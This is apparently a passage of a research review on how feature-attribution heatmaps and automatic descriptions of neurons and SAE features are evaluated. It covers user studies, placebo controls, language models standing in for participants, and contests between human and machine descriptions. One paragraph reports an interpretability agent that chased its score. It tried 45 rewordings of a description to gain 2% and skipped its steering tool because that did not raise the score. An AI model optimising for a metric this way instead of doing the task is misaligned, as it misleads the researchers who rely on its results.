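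The headline of Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* presents the gap between clinicians and heatmaps as a shortcoming of the heatmaps. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the radiologists marked where the disease was, not which parts of the image the network used. The practical advice in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) stays within the evidence. Each of the eight methods it tested on chest X-rays failed at least one of its criteria, so it recommended that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality use a model trained for that purpose.

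### What a mismatch means

Researchers have made similar comparisons with text. In SST-2, a collection of film reviews, people rated individual words from very negative to very positive, and several studies have scored attribution methods by how well they agree with these ratings. Other studies rely on a few persuasive examples. For instance, a method looks good if it marks "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite".

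In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that a network need not make its decisions the way people do. They trained the language model BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they deleted the questions and ran the model again, it gave the same answer as before for 64.0% of the items, and in most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

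A person would almost certainly mark the question as important, so a comparison with human marks would penalise a faithful attribution that gave the question little credit. The experiment shows that a mismatch with human marks is weak evidence against an attribution. It does not prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because the remaining input may have been sufficient, as with the OR rule for loans.

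Ju and colleagues think such comparisons have some value. Most attribution methods do not use the human marks, so any agreement with them could reflect what the model has learned. This reasoning fails if a method can produce sensible-looking results without drawing on what the model has learned, as Guided Backpropagation did when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. A researcher who finds agreement therefore needs a control, such as a heatmap produced without access to the model.

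Human marks can measure only the plausibility of an attribution. To learn whether a mismatch with human marks comes from the attribution or the model, researchers need separate evidence about the model, such as the lopsided training sets in the pneumonia study.

### Predicting what a model will do

Another approach is to ask whether people who see an attribution predict a model's output better than people who do not. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

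Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation at a time:

- LIME scores
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction
- Prototype, which shows a similar training example and the words or facts that made it similar
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction
- Composite, which combines the other four

In the forward simulation test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input, once without an explanation of the original output and once with it. The researchers chose inputs on which the model was right exactly half the time, so that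 knowledge of the subject alone would not help.

Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for text and 70.7% for personal data. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on personal data but by only 1.0 on text. Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test and lowered it by 2.6 in the forward test, although the fall could easily be due to chance. Composite, which gave students the most information, produced no clear improvement.

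Only the two large gains were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because among 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

One failure shows why a correct attribution may not help. The model had classified a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive. Anchor gave that word as the condition for the prediction, but the edited review replaced it with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave small weights to all five words it listed, which did not indicate that changing three of them would reverse the prediction. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved a general version of this problem.

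The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether a student would answer correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people to rate explanations is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they can use them.

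### Catching a model's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people an image, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap from either GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the small set of pixels that best supports the prediction. Another group saw three similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen.

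As a control, the researchers also gave one group heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in any image without access to the classifier. Comparisons with human marks need this kind of control. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for everyday images and for photographs of dog breeds.

| What participants saw with the label | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
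|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday images, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, although one contained no information about the classifier. Similar training images helped significantly more than GradCAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the training images than with the confidence alone. Most people do not know enough about dogs to notice when a heatmap or a similar-looking breed is misleading.

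These averages come from deliberately difficult images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, including a third that the researchers had subtly altered to fool it, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. To estimate performance in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. By this estimate, accuracy on everyday images was 80.8% for the classifier with an automatic confidence threshold, 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps helped here, including the one made without using the classifier, so part of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the object.

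A smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers had a similar result. The five who used GradCAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 76.7% of the time. The groups are too small for a precise estimate, but the results give no sign that expertise makes heatmaps more useful.

### Placebo explanations

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared attributions with a placebo. Medical researchers do this with drugs because patients may improve for reasons unrelated to a drug's ingredients. The researchers recruited 796 people online and showed each ten pairs of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles ones. Both were tested in New York, where the Los Angeles model was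 less accurate.

Participants saw a bar chart of feature scores for each model and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. Depending on the group, the scores came from SHAP, from the coefficients of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso), or, as a placebo, from a random number generator. Some groups saw charts for a dataset with 19 numerical features, and others for a sparser dataset with eight more features, most of them categorical.

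| Source of the scores | 19 features: % correct | Sparser data: % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

On the sparser data, people given random scores were right 60.2% of the time. Without a placebo group, a researcher might have compared a result like this with the 50% expected from guessing and concluded that the scores were useful. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, despite instructions not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right for six of the ten pairs on the sparser data and five of the ten on the other.

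Compared with the placebo of random scores, SHAP added 9.3 points on the sparser data and 3.1 points on the 19-feature data. Ridge added 5.6 points on the 19-feature data but did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on the sparser data. The ridge and lasso groups were also judging different models, so the differences between groups do not come from the explanations alone. The study used only ten pairs, which varied greatly in difficulty, so another ten might produce different results.

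### Improving a model

Helping someone predict a model's output is different from helping them improve the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals changed a model's training data and retrained it. One group used a dashboard with SHAP scores and simple rules that approximated the model. Another used a dashboard that described the data and its quality problems, and a third used both.

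The combined dashboard led to significantly more accurate models than either of the others. The one with SHAP scores came last, although the averages were close. This suggests that attributions are more useful to someone who can also see what is wrong with the data. Every group had a dashboard, so the experiment does not measure how much any of them helps compared with having none.

The style of an explanation can also affect which faults people notice. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. They found that some styles better exposed bias throughout the model, and others better exposed unequal treatment in a particular case. An explanation of the second kind could state that changing a defendant's race would change the prediction.

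### Why automatic scores were poor guides

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers have usually judged attribution methods by automatic scores. Nguyen and colleagues checked three of these scores against their participants' answers. All three measure how well a heatmap matches a box people have drawn around the object in the image. For GradCAM on everyday images, the scores' correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other case, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

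One reason is that a heatmap scores well for finding the object, which people can already see. Participants needed to know whether the label was wrong, but GradCAM often highlighted the main object whether the classifier was right or wrong, so a heatmap can score perfectly without helping them.

The correlations probably also understate the true relationship. Each condition had roughly 30 participants, who each answered 30 scored questions drawn from 450 images, so only about two people saw each image with a given explanation. Accuracy based on two answers is very noisy, and noise weakens a correlation. The comparison also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. It shows that the scores are poor at predicting which individual images a heatmap will help with, but provides less evidence about how well they rank whole methods.

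Another common automatic score requires no human marks. The researcher changes the words that a method scores highly and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Ju and colleagues point out that this test is itself an attribution method. If the researcher deletes one word at a time, it is identical to the method of removing one input. The test then measures how closely two attribution methods agree, and the result depends on how the researcher changes the text.

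They demonstrated this on film reviews with three methods. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg replaces it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE blanks out the rest of the sentence. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test blanks out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
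| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scored highest on the test that most resembled its own calculation, so the developer of any one of them could have reported the best result by choosing that test.

Another test checks whether an attribution method gives similar scores to two sentences with similar meanings. Ju and colleagues object that the model may process the sentences differently even when it gives them the same label, and a faithful method should then give them different scores. With only two possible labels, even a model that chose at random would often give both sentences the same one.

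They recommend that researchers stop competing on these tests. A less drastic response, in the spirit of Bilodeau and colleagues, would be to test only the changes to the input that matter to the user. Even then, a high score would show only that the attribution contains the right information. People would still have to draw the right conclusion from it, which the students who read about "bittersweet" could not do.

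### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies largely confirm earlier findings. Haag's meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025), pooled experiments on many kinds of explanation, and its 2026 version covers 4,589 participants. On average, people who received an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people who worked without AI, but only slightly better than people who received the prediction alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction, and researchers who left out a prediction-only group would wrongly credit it to the explanation.

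Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average effect may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also describes user studies in which explaining single predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing the model's confidence.

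*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) is an exception. It tested people who worked with Bayesian optimisation, in which software suggests the next settings to try in a search for the best result. Explanations improved their performance and understanding without making the task feel harder, and the study found no evidence that people relied on them too much. The format of the explanation made little difference.

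The effect of combining explanations is less clear. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own user study, suggests that combining several styles of explanation may work better than using one. This agrees with the experiment with healthcare professionals but not with the Composite condition in Hase and Bansal's study.

Small effects may also reflect how researchers have run these experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were correct, and none varied this experimentally. Without this feedback, people cannot learn which explanations to distrust, so most of the studies measure how people use an unfamiliar tool. They may underestimate what a radiologist or developer could gain from one after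 months of feedback.

### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers have tried to avoid the cost of human participants by replacing them with models. One option is to train a substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second network to predict the outputs of the first, once with the highest-scoring words marked and once without. The score is the gain in accuracy:

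score = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies a similar idea to translation. This approach can detect useful information in an attribution, but a network trained on thousands of examples can find patterns that a person would never notice in 16 examples.

Another option is to give a language model the instructions and materials that a participant would receive. Kenny and colleagues did this with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, using adaptations of five published human studies. They compared only how people and models ranked the explanations, because a model can rank them in the same order as people even when its average scores are far from the human averages.

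Let μ(i) be people's average score with explanation i, and let ε(i) be the language model's error in estimating it. The model is certain to rank explanations i and j correctly if

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ(i) − μ(j)|

In one study, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels, then answered test questions. They got 63.6% right after explanations of what would have changed the result and 61.4% after explanations of its causes. A language model that scored 20 points higher than people in both conditions would preserve this order. But if it scored 20 points higher in the first and 25 in the second, its results would be 83.6% and 86.4%, and explanations of causes would wrongly appear more helpful. Language models are therefore least reliable for comparing explanations whose effects on people differ only slightly, which the human studies suggest is common.

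The language models' rankings generally agreed with people's, most closely for models from OpenAI and Qwen. In a study of how explanations affect people's intention to watch something, GPT-5's average ratings correlated at 0.90 with the human averages across six conditions. Agreement was weaker for the experiment in which healthcare professionals improved a model: 12 of the 14 language models had a positive rank correlation with the human result, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five.

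The figure of 12 is less impressive than it looks, because about seven of the 14 models would pass by chance. Three conditions can appear in six orders, and three of those correlate positively with the correct one. The models also learned from much of the same text, so their results are not independent, and that text may include the published human results. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests with people.

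Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can do well at predicting a classifier's outputs without relying on the explanations they are given. They asked four models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with or without LIME scores, written reasons or descriptions of concepts inside the classifier. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three models and worsened those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

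The language models could often predict a classifier's outputs when given only the task and the names of the classes, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Their accuracy was above 70% on several datasets. The researchers had chosen texts on which the classifier was right half the time, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a language model had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

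The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. In a test of recognising dentists from their biographies, one method described the relevant concept with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The language model scored 71.2% with either description.

Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. If the classes are renamed "Class_0" and "Class_1", an explanation can help just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues built a sham explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat every concept-based method. They recommend including such a sham in every test of this kind, for much the same reason that Dinu and colleagues included random scores. They also recommend using several language models, difficult tasks and more examples of the classifier's errors.

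Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. But a stronger model will also be better at solving the task directly and working out what the hidden labels mean. Testing people on some of the same items would help show whether it is doing either. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) studies models' explanations of their own behaviour, using both human participants and language models.

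## Contests between human-written and machine-written descriptions

Since 2023, several teams have asked people and language models to describe the same neurons or features, then compared the descriptions. A language model has usually scored them too, so the scores depend partly on how well that model can use a description.

### Describing and scoring

Most of these contests follow the procedure OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). Researchers collect excerpts that activate a neuron or feature, and a model or person, the explainer, uses them to write a description of it. A second model or person, the scorer, then uses the description to predict the activations on new excerpts, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real values.

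According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each of OpenAI's descriptions from five excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers had set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 also acted as the scorer and predicted the activation at every token, a task known as simulation. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values:

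r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and predicted activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the predictions are no better than a constant guess. The score doesn't depend on scale, so a scorer that predicts 2 and 4 where the real values are 5 and 10 still scores 1.

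Simulation is slow because the scorer must produce a number for every token. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI released software with two faster tests, detection and fuzzing. Both treat a description as a rule for sorting texts. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that knowing when a feature is active matters more than knowing exactly how active it is, because most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of text.

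In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and says whether each one activates the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts, from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 20 random non-activating ones. In fuzzing, every excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the right tokens are marked. EleutherAI used 70 activating excerpts and marked the wrong tokens in 20 of them. Because each test had unequal numbers of the two kinds of excerpt, EleutherAI averaged the accuracy on each kind, so guessing scores about 50% on either test.

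A description can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature whose description was about web addresses that contain a query. The description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise that a marked web address fitted it, but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of the address would activate the feature.

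None of these tests examines what a neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI's team had a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the paper's gold standard. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions and measure how much the output changes. They compare this with the change when they replace the activations with their average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

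If the predictions are perfect, the output does not change and the score is 1. The team mostly used the correlation instead, because this test took a lot of compute and the two measures agreed reasonably well.

### A description that is too broad or too narrow

To show the two ways a description can fail, EleutherAI uses a hypothetical feature that is active only on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues had earlier reported a real "don't stop" neuron. They credit Leo Gao, a member of their team, with finding it and with first noticing that the automatic descriptions were too broad.

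This example uses three test phrases, "please don't stop", "it won't stop" and "at the bus stop", and counts each of the ten words as one token. The real activation is 10 on the first two occurrences of "stop" and 0 everywhere else. The scorer predicts 10 on all three occurrences when given the broad description "the word 'stop'", but only on the first when given the narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'".

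The formula gives 140 / √(160 × 210) = 0.76 for the broad description and 80 / √(160 × 90) = 0.67 for the narrow one. In detection, the broad description is right about both activating phrases and wrong about the bus stop, so its score is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%. The narrow description misses "it won't stop" but correctly excludes the bus stop, so its score is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%. The last two columns of the table show the results when a phrase without the word, such as "the soup was cold", replaces the bus stop.

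| Description | Simulation | Detection | Simulation, no bus stop | Detection, no bus stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 0.76 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.67 | 75% | 0.67 | 75% |

With the bus stop included, the broad description scores higher than the narrow one in simulation but lower in detection. Without it, the broad description scores perfectly on both tests. Randomly chosen texts seldom contain "stop", so they are more like the soup than the bus stop, and EleutherAI acknowledges that they are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. Its version of fuzzing has the same weakness because all the excerpts activate the feature, so a scorer with the broad description will correctly accept a mark on "stop" and reject one on "won't". Test items can also reveal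 the answer without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule that did not use the descriptions beat the language models at fuzzing.

The excerpts that an explainer sees can determine whether it describes a feature too narrowly or too vaguely. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of one feature from two sets of excerpts. The top-activating examples led to a description of buffers that separate or protect things. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that also covered words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider selection hid the pattern and led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The top-activating examples led to a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89.

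### From a human lead to a machine lead

In the first contest, which OpenAI reported in May 2023, even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Most of its descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

Atkinson and Feucht report the opposite result from another 2023 contest, in which machine-written descriptions scored higher than human ones, though on a different test. The method, SASC, had a language model summarise the short phrases that most activated certain features in the language model BERT. To test each description, a language model wrote new texts to fit it, and the researchers measured how far those texts raised the feature's activation. This test favours descriptions that lead to strongly activating texts and does not penalise a description for leaving out some of the cases in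 which the feature is active.

By 2024, human-written and machine-written descriptions had close scores. In EleutherAI's first comparison, one of its researchers described 35 features, language models described 350, and the scores were similar. Paulo and colleagues then collected human descriptions of 100 features. The table gives the median scores.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
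|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The human descriptions tied with those of the two larger models on detection and fuzzing and led on simulation. Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, but those two tests alone would have shown no difference. People may have led on simulation because they were more exact about which token mattered, although they had no advantage on fuzzing, which also tests individual tokens.

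Machine-written descriptions won more clearly in a contest run by the research organisation Transluce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find a strong human opponent, they had four experts describe a few neurons each. The one with consistently higher scores, who was one of the researchers, then described all 100. This expert was given the same examples as the machine and could revise a description after checking its score. The machine was a version of GPT-4o-mini that the team had trained on high-scoring descriptions.

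For each neuron, the researchers used one set of excerpts to choose the machine's best description and the expert's best description, then compared the two on another set. The machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 neurons. The scorer might have been biased towards the machine's descriptions, because the team had trained it on descriptions from a similar explainer, so the researchers repeated the scoring with Llama-3.1-70B, which had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine's descriptions scored higher on 65 neurons. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only modestly (p = 0.02).

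Changing the scorer lowered both averages by more than 0.2, several times the gap between the two explainers. Scores from different contests are therefore not comparable, and the higher score of Transluce's expert (0.55, against 0.36 for EleutherAI's people) does not show that the expert wrote better descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise finds that choices in the scoring pipeline are the main source of variation in scores.

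The machine also had more attempts, writing 25 descriptions of each neuron while the expert wrote and scored about three. Scores can vary widely between attempts. For one neuron, five machine-written candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", and the worst mentioned technical information and official documents. Choi and colleagues found that the average best score rises quickly after the first attempt and then levels off, so the expert's three attempts would have captured some but not all of this benefit. The contest therefore tested searching through many candidates as well as recognising a pattern.

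Small differences in wording also affected the results. The expert and the machine both described one neuron as responding to terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The machine's description gave three examples and scored 0.83, while the expert's gave seven and scored 0.74. Most readers would treat these as the same explanation, but their scores differ by more than the average gap between the expert and the machine.

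### Experts who did not write for the score

People did much worse in a contest by Parkhamchuk and Payne, who took part in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a supervised research programme on AI alignment. The pair compared three sets of descriptions of 27 SAE features in the small language model Gemma-2-2B. One set came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing and scoring features. Another came from an interpretability agent that could test its hypotheses on new texts, look at weak activations and steer the model by raising or lowering a feature while the model wrote. Experts in mechanistic interpretability wrote the third set, using similar tools on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine descriptions and did the evaluation.

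| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding test uses a separate model to check whether the activating excerpts are closer in meaning to the description than the other excerpts are. In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare the experts' detection score of 58% with the machines' averages over all three tests. The experts averaged 67.6% over the same tests, so the gap is smaller than in the summary, but still large.

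The experts' descriptions scored almost the same as the machine-written ones on the embedding test, which does not require a language model to apply the description as a rule. The experts therefore seem to have described the right subjects. Their descriptions scored worse on the two tests in which a scorer had to answer yes or no.

The clearest case is a feature that Delphi described as "The phrase 'so far'". The expert wrote that it was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's description scored 97.5% on detection and the expert's scored 59%. Both descriptions cover "so far", so a careful reader using either one would accept any excerpt containing that phrase. Delphi's near-perfect score suggests that the phrase appeared in almost all the activating excerpts, so adding the other phrases could have improved the score only slightly. But they should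 not have lowered it by 38 points unless many of the inactive excerpts contained "thus far" or "to date". It is more likely that the scorer misapplied the longer description.

Another expert description said that the feature predicted a next token related to applications. This description of the feature's effect on the output scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input patterns scored 85.5%. Detection tests whether a scorer can use a description to identify the texts that activate a feature, so a description of the feature's effect on the output gives the scorer little help even when it is correct. In a third case, the expert's description referred to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways and scored 30.5%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate when they tested it by hand. A description with no information would score about 50%, so the expert's description either was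 wrong about the test excerpts or led the scorer to the wrong answers.

The experts also tried to cover weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that these make up more than 98% of a feature's activations and look much noisier than the top-activating examples. Covering them should improve scores on a test that includes them, but it requires qualifications and exceptions, which the researchers think confused the scorer.

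The experts had written to satisfy five criteria: a description should cover most activations, be brief, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries and mention any effect on the output. Transluce's expert could see the score and revise to improve it, which may be one reason that expert came much closer to matching the machine, although the two studies also differed in the models, units and tests they used. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that people do not always write for high detection and fuzzing scores, and that descriptions people find good might need a different kind of test.

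The agent's behaviour shows how writing for the score can discourage investigation. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then tried 45 rewordings of its description to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for steering the model, because learning about a feature's effects did not raise the score. Its scores correlated at 0.81 with Delphi's, and its descriptions became more like Delphi's as the researchers revised its instructions.

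Parkhamchuk and Payne judge the human-written descriptions better by their five criteria, but they did not have people predict activations from each set. The contest shows that the machine-written descriptions worked better with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer, but not which set would be more useful to a person.

### What was wrong with the automatic descriptions

Before running the contest, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features against the same criteria. They judged 19 of the descriptions (38%) faulty. With only 50 features, the true rate could be from about a quarter to a half.

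| Fault | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes inputs when the feature is better explained by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

Only two of the 50 were false. Delphi described one of these features as responding to short pieces of text, when it actually responds to tokens ending in "u". Another description was accurate but used 89 words to list markers of days and times, when it could have said that the feature responds to times in formal announcements of events. A developer who wants a rough label could still use many of the 19, but someone who plans to steer the model needs to know how the features affect its output.

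In earlier work, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words associated with reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs. They devised a test that amplifies a feature while the model writes, then measures how much the resulting text helps in guessing the feature's description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some that looked impossible to explain may have had the wrong kind of description.

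Newer systems describe both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) writes a separate description of each and then tries to relate them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also scores the two separately, which allows a fairer contest than the one in the SPAR project.

The comparison used a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had already sorted the circuit's neurons into eight groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say Austin". An expert and a language model each wrote two descriptions of every group from the same information. One description was used to predict which words in the prompt activated the group, and the other to predict which next words the group made more or less likely. The scores are again correlations.

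On inputs, the expert averaged 0.779 and the machine 0.774, and each was ahead on four groups. On outputs, the expert averaged 0.648 and the machine 0.812, with the machine ahead on seven groups and tied on the eighth. The expert lost by a wide margin on outputs even though this test measured them, so their omission from earlier tests cannot be the only reason that experts lose.

This contest still favoured the machine in two ways. Arora and colleagues kept the best of the machine's 20 descriptions for each group, and for outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both explainer and scorer. A model may apply its own phrasing more easily than a person's. Eight groups from one circuit are also too few to show how people and machines compare in general.

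### Whether the features set a limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest another possible explanation, that the machines could not improve because many SAE features have no clean description. If so, a better explainer would not help. They call the experts' low scores weak evidence for this limit.

The low scores are poor evidence of a ceiling, because a ceiling limits the best possible score, and a low score shows only that one way of writing descriptions works badly. The machines had not reached a ceiling either. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent.

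They have better evidence that scores depend heavily on the feature. They measured how much of a feature's total activation falls on its most common token. The best of the three descriptions averaged 91.6% for the five features where this share was at least half, and 76.7% for the five where it was below a tenth. Choi and colleagues also found that the expert and the machine tended to score well on the same neurons.

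An early experiment at OpenAI shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The researchers adjusted the direction in the model's activity that GPT-4 had to describe, rather than improving the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score in one layer was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for ordinary neurons. But the researchers had adjusted the directions to raise the score, so the model itself may make little use of them.

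A feature can also fail to respond to texts that fit its pattern. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new texts to match features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9. The researchers mixed 62 of the texts that failed to activate their feature with texts that did activate it. People who did not know which were which rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it. If people cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, a better-written description is unlikely to separate them. Some of the faults that Parkhamchuk and Payne blamed on Delphi may therefore be faults in the features.

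*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether failures to describe 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B were due to the automatic explainers or to the features themselves. Three experts each gave a final verdict by hand on about 90 to 110 features, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. By these estimates, the automatic descriptions explained 45% to 51% of the features well, while 43% to 46% of the features had no coherent pattern to describe. The explainers had missed a real pattern in only 5% to 9%.

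These percentages are rough, because the classifier's labels were much less accurate than the experts' own when the researchers checked a sample. But the hand-made labels show the same pattern, with the experts blaming an incoherent feature 61 times and a poor description 20 times. A low score cannot replace this kind of diagnosis. When Kim and colleagues assigned the categories by automatic scores alone, they identified only 10% of the incoherent features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67% to 87%.

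"No coherent pattern" can also mean that nobody has found the pattern yet, and at least some of these features take more than one attempt to describe. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents formed hypotheses about hard-to-describe features, tested them on new texts and revised their descriptions. Their predictions were 7.7% more accurate than those of existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to parallels between ideas. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent worked similarly but did not beat Delphi. However, they tested it on a mixture of easy and hard features, and repeated experiments help more with the hard ones.

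## Checks on the automatic scores

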